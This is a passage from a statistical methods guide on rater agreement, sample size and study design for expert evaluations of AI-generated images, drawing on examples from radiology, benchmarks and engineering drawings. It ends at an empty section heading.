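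Agreement statistics measure how much raters differ from one another, and showing a rater the same images twice reveals that rater's own inconsistency. Neither method can reveal a shared bias, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. In a study by Wu and colleagues, two neuroradiologists largely agreed on which MRI scans looked synthetic, although they could hardly tell which ones were. To find a shared bias, researchers need either images with a known answer, such as real X-rays with confirmed diagnoses or drawings with planted errors, or a second panel of raters with a different background.

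Asking the same rater again doesn't remove such a bias either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models that grade essays. Repeated grading made their scores more consistent, but on most tests the models were still less accurate than a second trained human.

### Agreement on categories

The percentage of images on which two raters agree is easy to understand, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

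$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater gave the same proportion of each answer without looking at the images. If both raters call half of the images synthetic, they would agree on 50% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative when the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

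Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each image, the analyst calculates the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. If two raters say "synthetic" and one says "real", one of the three pairs agrees. The average over all images replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ comes from the overall proportion of each answer. Different people can rate different images, but every image needs the same number of ratings.

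*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests how image generators handle negation in prompts, had 36 people check 600 images, with three people per image. All three agreed on 84.9% of the statements they checked. If the only answers were yes and no, this means any two of them agreed about 90% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.724.

Papers often translate kappa into words, using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits are arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, because kappa depends heavily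 on how common each answer is.

### How 90% agreement can give a negative kappa

Suppose two raters judge 100 images with these results:

| | Rater 2 says "real" | Rater 2 says "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 says "real" | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1 says "synthetic" | 5 | 0 |

If two raters each label 95 of 100 images "real" and give the same label to 90 of them, their agreement is 90%. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

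The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 in response. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out, for *K* categories with overall shares π,

$$p_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

This estimate cannot exceed 0.5 and shrinks as one answer becomes more common. In the example, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89.

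AC1 can be as misleading as kappa, even though its value here looks more reasonable. Two raters who ignore the images and each call a random 5% of them synthetic will agree about 90.5% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than for the raters in the table. AC1 therefore can't show whether the raters were responding to the images. If agreement is fixed at 90%, both coefficients are 0.80 when answers are evenly split, but AC1 rises and kappa falls as answers become more lopsided. Geijer and colleagues warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, and note that some statisticians doubt whether the two coefficients can be compared.

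The negative kappa does reflect the fact that these raters never agreed that an image was synthetic. Reporting agreement separately for each answer shows this most clearly. The other rater agreed with 180 of the 190 "real" answers (95%) and with none of the ten "synthetic" answers. A study measuring whether raters agree about rare errors should include more images with those errors, because no coefficient can make up for having only ten relevant answers.

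The paradox also affects real studies such as *AnimalFarm* (2026), which examines hateful generated images of human-like animals. Two people labelled each image as hateful or not. They disagreed on only 4.0% of the images, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.562. These figures imply that only about 5% of the labels belonged to the rarer category. *AnimalFarm* reports both numbers, which is good practice.

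### Agreement on scores

Kappa counts a disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. For two raters, weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and copes with missing answers. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

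$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between scores for the same image, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole study. For categories without an order, every disagreement counts as 1. Other versions suit ordinal scales, so researchers should state which version they used.

In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists scored teaching material written by AI. Alpha was 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries but only 0.048 for multiple-choice questions, which *MedTutor* attributes to criteria that may need more detail. Alpha can also be near zero when nearly every question gets the same mark, so it helps to look at the scores before rewriting the scoring guide.

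The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from real differences between images, one from some raters being stricter than others, and the rest is noise:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

This version measures absolute agreement. The version for consistency leaves out the rater term, so it ignores strictness. The difference is easy to see with two engineers who score four drawings:

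| | Drawing 1 | Drawing 2 | Drawing 3 | Drawing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Engineer B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

B always scores one point lower, so the engineers rank the drawings identically, and the ICC for consistency and the ordinary correlation are both 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77 because it counts the one-point difference. Unweighted kappa is −0.23 because the engineers never give the same score.

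Consistency is enough if the aim is to rank images and every rater scores all of them. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that researchers need absolute agreement to select images above a fixed score. If the manufacturer accepts drawings that score at least 3, three of the four would pass on A's scores but only two on B's.

Geijer and colleagues list four decisions behind every ICC, and a paper should report them all:

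1. Did the same raters score every image?
2. Do the raters stand for a larger population of raters, or do the conclusions concern only these people?
3. Does the ICC describe one rater's scores or the average of several?
4. Does it measure consistency or absolute agreement?

They also cite advice to use at least 30 varied images and three raters. The following table, which adapts their recommendations, matches coefficients to types of answer:

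| Type of answer | Two raters | Three or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, or categories without an order | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if answers are missing |
| Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data, or ICC |
| Slider or measurement | ICC, with a Bland–Altman plot | ICC |

A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between two raters' scores for each image against the average of those scores. In Geijer and colleagues' plot, one rater scored higher than the other at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end, even though the correlation between their scores was 0.94.

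All these coefficients depend on the images as well as the raters. In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 people scored picture stories from eight generation methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal was 0.60. When the researchers kept only four of the methods, it rose to 0.86. A better explanation for the rise than reliable ratings is that people agree more easily when the images differ more. *LogiStory* partly acknowledges this, but presents the rise as confirmation that the ratings are reliable. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone choosing between similar methods.

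### The reliability of an average

Averaging over raters cancels out part of their noise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of *k* raters from the ICC of a single rater, ρ:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, studied how image generators handle figurative language. Given the prompt "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", a model may draw an actual dragon. Twelve people each judged 30 images without knowing their source. They answered four questions, including whether the model had wrongly drawn the comparison as an object. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.784 for a single rater, so for the mean of 12 raters the formula gives

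$$\rho_{12}=\frac{12\times0.784}{1+11\times0.784}=\frac{9.408}{9.624}=0.978$$

which matches the value that Ma and colleagues report. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The 0.978 applies to the average score of a panel of 12 such people. Anyone who plans to have one person check each image should look at the 0.784.

A high ICC for averaged ratings can hide raters who are close to useless. If one of the 12 had answered at random, with the same mean and spread as the others, the single-rater ICC would have fallen to about 0.65, but the averaged ICC only to 0.96. Even a panel of 12 poor raters, with a single-rater ICC of 0.25, would have an averaged ICC of 0.80.

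*Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* had fifteen people rate how well dogs searched for explosives. For the search pattern, the averaged ICC was 0.804, above the study's threshold of 0.7 for good reliability, but the single-rater ICC was only 0.215. One pair of raters had a correlation of −0.71, meaning that dogs rated higher by one tended to be rated lower by the other.

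Papers should therefore report both versions, along with each rater's correlation with the mean of the other raters' scores. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports both versions for three raters who scored chatbots' answers about spinal surgery. The ICC for patient safety was 0.246 for one rater and 0.494 for the average of three. Because of these values, the researchers called their safety comparisons between chatbots provisional.

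### Common rater effects

Some disagreement is random, but much of it follows patterns that researchers can look for and design against.

| Effect | What the rater does | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Scores everything lower than others do | A low mean on images that others also rated | Have everyone rate every image, or at least a shared set |
| Central tendency | Avoids the ends of the scale | Few 1s and 5s, even for images chosen as extreme | Write an anchor for every point and show extreme examples in training |
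| Halo | Lets one impression affect every item | A planted cosmetic flaw lowers the score for accuracy | Use concrete items, and collect different ratings in separate passes |
| Order | Judges early images differently from later ones | Scores rise or fall with position | Use a new random order for each rater, after practice images |
| Contrast | Compares each image with the one before | Higher scores after poor images | Use random order, and avoid long runs of good or bad images |
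| Fatigue | Pays less attention over time | Later answers are faster, more uniform and less repeatable | Schedule breaks and short sessions |
| Drift | Gradually changes standards | Repeated images score differently in later sessions | Review the anchors before each session, and mix all generators in every session |

A rater's severity can affect scores more than the differences a study is trying to measure. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent in two-week batches. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on events, such as whether the video froze. An engineer's severity should likewise affect answers to "How clear is this drawing?" more than answers to "Is the washer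 missing?"

When raters score different images, the analyst can estimate their severity only if their assignments overlap. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. Researchers can also measure agreement on a subset of the data. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (2026), professionals from the digital art industry rated restored pictures, and the researchers calculated alpha from a random 10% of the data, obtaining values from 0.73 to 0.81.

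The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity together with the quality of the images. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adapted here to images,

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\lambda_j-\tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives score *k* instead of the score just below it. θ is the quality of image *n*, δ is how hard it is to score well on item *i*, λ is the severity of rater *j*, and τ is the threshold for score *k*. A rater whose severity is 0.7 above average has about half the usual odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the order of the thresholds shows whether the scale is working properly. If they are out of order, raters may not be able to tell neighbouring points apart.

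The standard model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every image and throughout the study. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions both assumptions and considers the order in which raters see items. Such models need a lot of data, so preventing drift in strictness is more practical than modelling it for a panel of four radiologists.

Halo is hard to prove from correlations alone. In Rondini and colleagues' study of drawings, a single factor explained most of the variation in five different ratings, but this may be because good artists draw well in every respect. Planted errors are a clearer test. If an engineer gives a drawing a lower score for accuracy after someone has changed only its shading, the shading must have influenced the score.

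Showing the images in random order spreads the effects of order, contrast and fatigue across all the generators. With few raters, most of one generator's images can still fall late in the session by chance, so it is safer to use counterbalancing, in which half the raters see version A of an item first and half see version B first.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these remedies to test whether harmful material, such as a forged record, is more effective as an image than as plain text. Its protocol gives each of five raters one version of 100 items in the first session and the other version seven days later, in a new random order. Each session has five blocks of 20 items with breaks between them, and raters can answer "unable to assess". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that raters may still remember the items after a week, and that an odd number of raters makes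 perfect counterbalancing impossible.

If raters score all of Model A's images in March and all of Model B's in April, a difference in scores could come from the models or from a change in the raters, even if the images are randomised within each session.

### Hidden repeats and exclusion rules

*ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats in its test of a generator that lets users request a particular level of a visual quality, such as how translucent a bar of soap looks. Fifteen people rated the soap's apparent translucency on a seven-point scale, and 15 rated the apparent slip resistance of tyre treads on a five-point scale. Each rater saw 40 images in random order, eight of them repeated, without knowing which level the generator had aimed for.

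Before the analysis, Tang and colleagues decided to exclude any rater who used only one or two different scores, or whose two scores for repeated images differed by more than two points on average. No rater met either criterion. The team then averaged each rater's two scores for a repeated image so that the image did not count twice.

The researchers fixed the rules in advance, so they could not drop people whose answers they disliked. But the two-point limit was too lenient for the tyres. Two scores picked at random from a five-point scale differ by 1.6 points on average, so most people who ignored the images would have passed. A one-point limit would have caught about nine in ten of them. On the seven-point scale, random scores differ by 2.3 points on average, and the two-point limit would have caught roughly two in three.

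Tang and colleagues also ran a paired test, in which people chose which of two rows of images showed a clearer progression. They showed eight of the pairs again with the rows swapped. They excluded anyone who gave the same answer on every screen, or who chose the same method both times in fewer than four of the eight repeated pairs. Swapping the rows helps identify people who favour one position, but someone guessing would still pass the repeat test about 64% of the time. Eight repeats are too few to judge one person precisely, but 15 raters would provide 120 comparisons, enough to estimate how consistent the panel is.

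Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) excluded a rater whose scores agreed too little with the others'. Their benchmark, *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tests whether image generators fall back on stereotypes. Thirteen student volunteers from their own research group rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each of 300 images reflected a stereotype, in two rounds. One student's scores had an average correlation with the others' of 0.27 in the first round and 0.30 in the second. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.40 in advance, so they dropped the student before the analysis. Every other rater exceeded 0.50.

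The remaining 12 had an average correlation of 0.65 and an alpha of 0.57. The student's figures imply that the average correlation would have been about 0.59 with all 13. The difference is modest, but it shows the problem with the rule. Removing people who disagree raises the agreement measured among the rest.

The excluded student may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed, and a correlation can't show which. Suppose two of ten radiologists notice that a generator always draws the same rib too short, and mark its images down. Excluding them would raise the panel's agreement but make its scores less accurate.

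It is therefore safer to exclude raters whose own ratings are inconsistent, or who miss planted errors as suggested earlier, than raters who disagree with their colleagues. A study that does exclude raters for disagreement should measure agreement on separate images and report its results with and without the excluded raters. Dai and colleagues at least disclose their threshold and the excluded rater's figures, so readers can estimate the effect of the exclusion.

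### When disagreement is information

Low agreement may be due to the question rather than poor raters. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), raters first gave each image a single score for visual faults. Alpha was 0.39, and the highest and lowest scores were far apart for 62.2% of the images. When raters marked the faulty areas with a brush instead, alpha rose to 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.89). They had apparently been seeing many of the same faults but weighing them differently.

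Disagreement can also come from the images. The people who labelled images for *AnimalFarm* rarely disagreed about explicit props, such as a noose, but often disagreed about ambiguous clothing or colours. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, alpha was 0.65 for gender stereotypes, 0.37 for disability and 0.11 for nationality. The disability figure comes from only three cases and the nationality figure from two, but it makes sense that people would disagree about qualities that are hard to show in a picture.

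Expert studies should keep the spread of scores for each image as well as the average. An X-ray averages 3 if four radiologists all find it mediocre and give it a 3, but also if two give it a 1 and two give it a 5. When scores split like this, the researchers should ask each side what they saw. Two of the radiologists may have noticed a missing pleural line, or the line may be so faint that a real X-ray would divide them too. Including real images helps to tell these cases apart because it shows how much the same radiologists normally disagree.

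### Combining the judgements

Averaging suits ratings on a scale when every rater has scored every image. It keeps more information than a vote, but it can hide a split like the one above.

A majority vote suits yes/no questions. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three tend to miss the same things, voting adds nothing. Voting is also a bad way to handle serious errors that are easy to miss. If one of three engineers sees that a seal faces the wrong way, someone should check the drawing against the pump so that the other two can't outvote a correct observation.

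Votes can also hide how close a decision was. For *AnimalFarm*, a third person settled each disagreement and labelled 66.2% of the disputed images hateful, so each of those labels depended on one person's opinion. Researchers who use such labels as an answer key should mark the disputed images and check whether their conclusions change when they exclude those images.

Discussion is most useful when the raters can point to evidence, for instance when deciding whether a real X-ray shows a collapsed lung. It can correct an oversight that a vote would preserve, but it brings back the risk that raters defer to a senior colleague. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting exactly how the raters reached a consensus.

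The raters should therefore record their scores separately before they talk. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of how well image generators use knowledge of the world, reports an alpha of 0.72, calculated from three people's initial scores before anyone reviewed the discrepancies. Calculating alpha after the review would have measured how well the raters had settled their differences rather than how similarly they saw the images. *KnowVis* also reports that the highest and lowest scores for an image differed by one point in 30.2% of cases and by two or more in 12.8%.

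## Choosing the images and deciding how many images and raters

Even careful, consistent raters will overrate a generator if they see only its best images. To avoid this, the researchers fix the prompts and the model's settings, generate a set number of images for each prompt, and use software to select the study images at random. They discard a file only under a rule they wrote beforehand, such as "blank or unreadable", and report how many files the rule removed.

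Many studies use hand-picked images instead. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured how much difference this makes. They generated more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that did not look AI-generated at first glance. Visitors to a public website judged these and 149 real photographs, giving 539,749 answers, and recognised 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones. The paper's total of almost 750,000 answers covers 1,083 images, including those from a second phase.

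For the second phase, Kamali and colleagues took the prompts behind 39 of the hand-picked images, generated at least 11 new images from each, and showed all 482 without selection. For 35 of the 39 prompts, the hand-picked image was harder to recognise as AI-generated than the average new one. In one Stable Diffusion example, people recognised the hand-picked image 37% of the time and twelve new images from the same prompt between 42% and 83% of the time.

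Hand-picking can also distort comparisons between models. Among the hand-picked portraits, people recognised 76% of Midjourney's, 74% of Stable Diffusion's and 73% of Firefly's as AI-generated, so Firefly's looked the most realistic by a small margin. But selection had lowered the recognition rate by 19.0 percentage points for Firefly and 16.9 for Stable Diffusion, and by only 7.8 for Midjourney. With a random draw, Midjourney's might well have looked the most realistic. The evidence for this is limited because the 39 prompts were split between three models and did not all ask for portraits.

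Researchers can also select images after collecting the answers. Kamali and colleagues left out 68 synthetic and 4 real images that people had classified correctly more than 90% of the time. This was reasonable because they wanted to study ambiguous images, but it means the 76% figure excludes the most obvious fakes.

Hand-picking images is appropriate if it imitates how people will use the generator. For example, if a publisher's designers always generate four drawings and keep the best, someone outside the panel can do the same for every prompt in the study. The ratings then measure the generator and the selection together, so the paper should report the ratio of images kept to images generated.

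### Strata and matched real images

A random draw may contain very few difficult cases. Researchers can prevent this by dividing the images into strata, for example by disease, sex or difficulty, and drawing a fixed number from each. The mix needs to be the same for every generator. Kamali and colleagues compared three models on portraits alone because portraits made up three quarters of their Stable Diffusion images but about 30% of the images from the other two models.

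If the strata have different shares in the study than in real use, the overall result should weight each stratum by its share in real use. Suppose an engineer checks 60 simple and 60 complex pump drawings and finds errors in 5% of the simple ones and 30% of the complex ones. The plain average is 17.5%, but if 90% of the drawings in the manual are simple, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%.

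Real images should match the synthetic ones on anything that raters could mistake for a clue to the source, such as style. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports an online test, apparently the one that Chen and colleagues analysed, in which people sorted 50 pictures into human-made and AI-generated, with a median score of 60%. Only one of the several Impressionist-style pictures, a Gauguin, was human-made. Most people took the AI-generated ones for human work and the Gauguin for AI, so their scores partly depended on which styles happened to come from which source.

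The organiser had also hand-picked both the AI images and the human works, rejecting AI images with misshapen hands and human works with obvious signs of their origin, and acknowledges that this made the test unrepresentative. In an expert study, researchers should draw the real images at random too, preferably from images that the generator did not train on. Matching the real images to the AI ones can hide a real fault, as equalising the files can, for example if researchers pick unusually symmetrical real X-rays because the generator makes lungs too symmetrical.

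For a fixed number of images, using many prompts with one output each is usually best. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to recognise, so each extra output adds less information than an image from a new prompt. A second output for some prompts is useful if users need to know how consistent the generator is.

### What a test with 20 images can show

In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, Alhjori, Alharbi and Alowidi (2026) generated images of the inner lining of the eyelid, which doctors can check for signs of anaemia. Two clinical experts each judged ten real and ten synthetic images. One was right 50% of the time and the other 60%, and the paper concludes that neither could reliably tell the real images from the synthetic ones.

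Twenty answers are too few to support that conclusion. For a share *p̂* of correct answers out of *n*, the Wilson 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

This gives intervals of 30% to 70% for the first expert and 39% to 78% for the second. Both include 68.7%, which is what Wang and colleagues' radiologists would have scored on an even mix of real and synthetic X-rays, and those radiologists could clearly tell the two apart.

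An expert has to get at least 15 of 20 images right to score significantly better than guessing. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will do this only about 42% of the time, so a test this small will usually fail to detect even that level of ability. The paper also reports no significant difference in realism scores between the real and synthetic images, but that comparison used only ten of each.

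The choice of images also limits the conclusion, because the model made each synthetic image by lightly altering a real one. In the tests used to set the strength of the alteration, these lightly altered images had an average structural similarity of 0.967 to their originals. With the strongest alterations, similarity fell to 0.286 and the FID rose from about 21 to 119. Even a large study of the lightly altered images would show little about how well the model can draw an eyelid from scratch.

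### Testing for equivalence

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a result may be non-significant because there is no difference that matters, or because the study is too small or too noisy to detect one. Researchers need an equivalence test to tell which is the case.

The usual method is two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose an equivalence margin, for example 10 percentage points either side of 50%. They then test whether they can reject a true accuracy of 60% or higher, and whether they can reject one of 40% or lower. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that accuracy is equivalent to guessing within that margin. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% at one end. For the eyelid expert who got exactly half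 the images right, the interval runs from 33% to 67%, so the result is inconclusive.

If true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent answers required for a margin δ is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times0.25}{\delta^2}$$

The first number sets the 5% level of each test. The second gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of showing equivalence when raters are guessing. A margin of 10 points requires about 214 answers and a margin of 5 points about 857, because halving the margin quadruples the number. If true accuracy is 53%, which is closer to the limit, the 10-point margin requires about 314.

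A result can differ significantly from 50% and still fall within the equivalence margin. If 53% of 2,000 independent answers are correct, the 95% interval is about 51% to 55%, which excludes 50% but stays within 10 points of it. The raters can probably detect something, but too little to matter if the 10-point margin is sensible.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and an R package for these calculations, and Tomek and colleagues offer a free online calculator. These tools assume that the answers, or the pairs of answers, are independent.

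### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest difference that would not change anyone's decision. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, what result would change clinical practice and whether the field has a standard range. Studies of synthetic images have no standard range, so researchers have to justify their own margin before they see the results.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, show how hard it is to justify a margin. Working at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they tested whether a neural network could stand in for people who judge simulated brain scans. The task was to tell a short line from a pair of dots. They set a margin of 10 percentage points, partly because the study was a proof of concept and partly because readers in an earlier breast-imaging study had AUCs from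 0.631 to 0.905. That range shows that readers differ, but it doesn't show that a difference of 0.1 is harmless.

In one of their four comparisons, the network was right 95% of the time and the people 89%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.4 to 9.5 points, just inside the margin. But the people made about twice as many errors as the network, and few would call that similar performance. When accuracy is close to 100%, researchers should either use a narrower margin in percentage points or set the margin on the error rate.

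Researchers could set a benchmark for a real-or-synthetic test by asking the same radiologists to tell real X-rays from two hospitals apart. If the radiologists are right 60% of the time, and everyone accepts mixing X-rays from those hospitals in a training set, a limit of 60% correct for telling synthetic images from real ones is easy to defend. The task also matters, because a score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 on single images, if the rater favours neither answer, but only 0.36 in a paired choice.

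For questions about correctness, the margin should be based on the harm that errors cause. For a rare and serious error, it is simpler to set a maximum rate. If an engineer checks 59 randomly drawn pump drawings and finds no reversed seal, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such drawings have one. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 drawings with no reversed seal. Both numbers hold only if the engineer never misses a reversed seal.

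### Why answers from the same rater count for less

The 214 answers in the equivalence test must be independent, but answers from one rater are usually more alike than answers from different raters. A sharp-eyed radiologist will be right more often than a colleague on the whole set. The design effect measures the cost. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students taught in groups, and it applies equally to answers grouped by rater:

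$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per rater and ρ is the intraclass correlation, or how alike two answers from the same rater are. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

Suppose a study needs 214 independent answers and has four raters judge 54 images each, which gives 216 answers. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 53 × 0.05, or 3.65, so the 216 answers are equivalent to about 59 independent answers. That value of ρ is not extreme. When average accuracy is about 50%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in the raters' true accuracies.

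Giving the same four raters more images won't solve the problem, because each rater's answers can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, which is 20 here, or 80 for all four raters. Fifteen raters with 48 images each would be enough, as would 20 raters with 22 images each. The second option needs 440 answers instead of 720, but the researchers have to recruit and train five more people.

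Images from the same prompt also form a cluster. If ρ is 0.3 within each cluster, 120 images from 12 prompts give only about as much information as 32 images from separate prompts.

### Why more raters can't replace more images

*Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, mentioned earlier, had plenty of raters but few images. Thirty-two gastroenterologists sorted 24 images into real, synthetic and augmented (real images that software had flipped, cropped or recoloured). Only eight were synthetic, four from a CycleGAN and four from a diffusion model.

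The gastroenterologists recognised the CycleGAN images as synthetic in all 128 answers and the diffusion images in only 29 of 128, or 22.7%. The paper gives 95% intervals of 97.1% to 100% and 16.3% to 30.6%, respectively. These intervals treat the 128 answers as independent, although the answers concern only four images.

The intervals may roughly describe how gastroenterologists would judge those particular images, but they are much too narrow to describe how they would judge the generators' images in general. If only half of the CycleGAN's images were obviously synthetic, all four in a random draw would be obvious one time in 16. Likewise, a diffusion model whose images often have glaring faults could produce four good ones by luck. Asking 3,200 gastroenterologists about the same eight images would not reduce this uncertainty about the generators.

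The reason is clear from the standard error (SE) of an average recognition rate when *R* raters all judge the same *I* images:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{I\times R}$$

More raters reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 percentage points for images, 11 for raters and 44 for noise:

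| Images | Raters | Answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 320 | 1,280 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 4 | 128 | 7.6 |
| 320 | 4 | 1,280 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 5.0 |

With only four images, using ten times as many raters barely improves the estimate. Studies with many images and few raters have a similar problem, though it is less severe here. Eight raters judging 64 images each give a better estimate than four raters judging 320 each, with less than half as many ratings.

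### Multi-reader multi-case methods and software

Researchers in diagnostic imaging have dealt with this problem for decades using multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) methods, in which a case is a patient or an image. They use a pilot study to estimate how much results vary between cases, between readers and through noise, and then predict how precise a larger study would be with any number of cases and readers.

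Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a free program for this. Their example uses data from five radiologists who looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 114 patients with two kinds of MRI. The program calculates how large a new study must be to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC:

| Readers | Patients needed |
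|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000, if any number is enough |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

These numbers apply to conclusions about radiologists in general. Conclusions about only the five radiologists in the study need 126 patients instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for general conclusions. If there are fewer, they advise limiting the conclusions to the readers who took part.

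To compare two image generators, researchers can treat each prompt as a case and each generator as a type of scan, and have every rater judge both images for each prompt. Real and synthetic images usually don't come in such pairs. When they don't, researchers should choose the program's design in which each case appears under only one of the two conditions.

Hillis and Schartz generally advise planning for the smallest difference that matters in practice, rather than simply for the difference seen in the pilot. A pilot may show a large difference by chance, and a main study planned around that difference would be too small.

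The FDA's free *iMRMC* software also plans and analyses these studies, through a graphical interface or from the command line. According to Gallas's *Package 'iMRMC'*, the R version can handle missing answers and studies in which readers see different cases.

All of these programs need pilot data or informed guesses. *QICOM* (2026), which presents free software for blinded image assessment, suggests eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats for a feasibility study. It states that calculating the sample size for a confirmatory study requires a pilot first, so those numbers are not a recommended size for a confirmatory study.

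### Partial designs

In a fully crossed study, every rater judges every image. A partial design gives each rater a subset of the images, so the study can include more images without giving any rater more work. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) illustrates several versions, from purely random assignment to balanced plans in which every rater has the same workload and every image is judged by the same number of raters.

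Yu and colleagues used an extreme version, in which four people judged 160 pairs of images each, with no overlap. They had first run a pilot in which three people judged the same 50 pairs. Based on the pilot estimates, the standard error of the four people's average score is about 1.1 percentage points. It would have been about 1.7 for the same amount of work if all four had judged the same 160 pairs. But no pair in the main study has two judgements, so the study can't show whether the raters agree.

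The design of *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), a study of software for genetic diagnosis, would also suit a comparison of image generators. Fifteen readers each assessed nine of 45 cases, three without help and three with each of two AI systems. Three different readers assessed each case, one under each condition. If three image generators replaced the three conditions, each prompt would get one rating per generator, and no rater would see the same prompt twice.

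Random assignment is easier to organise but can divide the work unevenly among raters. In *DALPHIN* (2026), which compared AI systems with pathologists, each reader reviewed between 3 and 55 cases, so a few readers could dominate a simple average, as in the highway study.

### A plan for 50 expert hours

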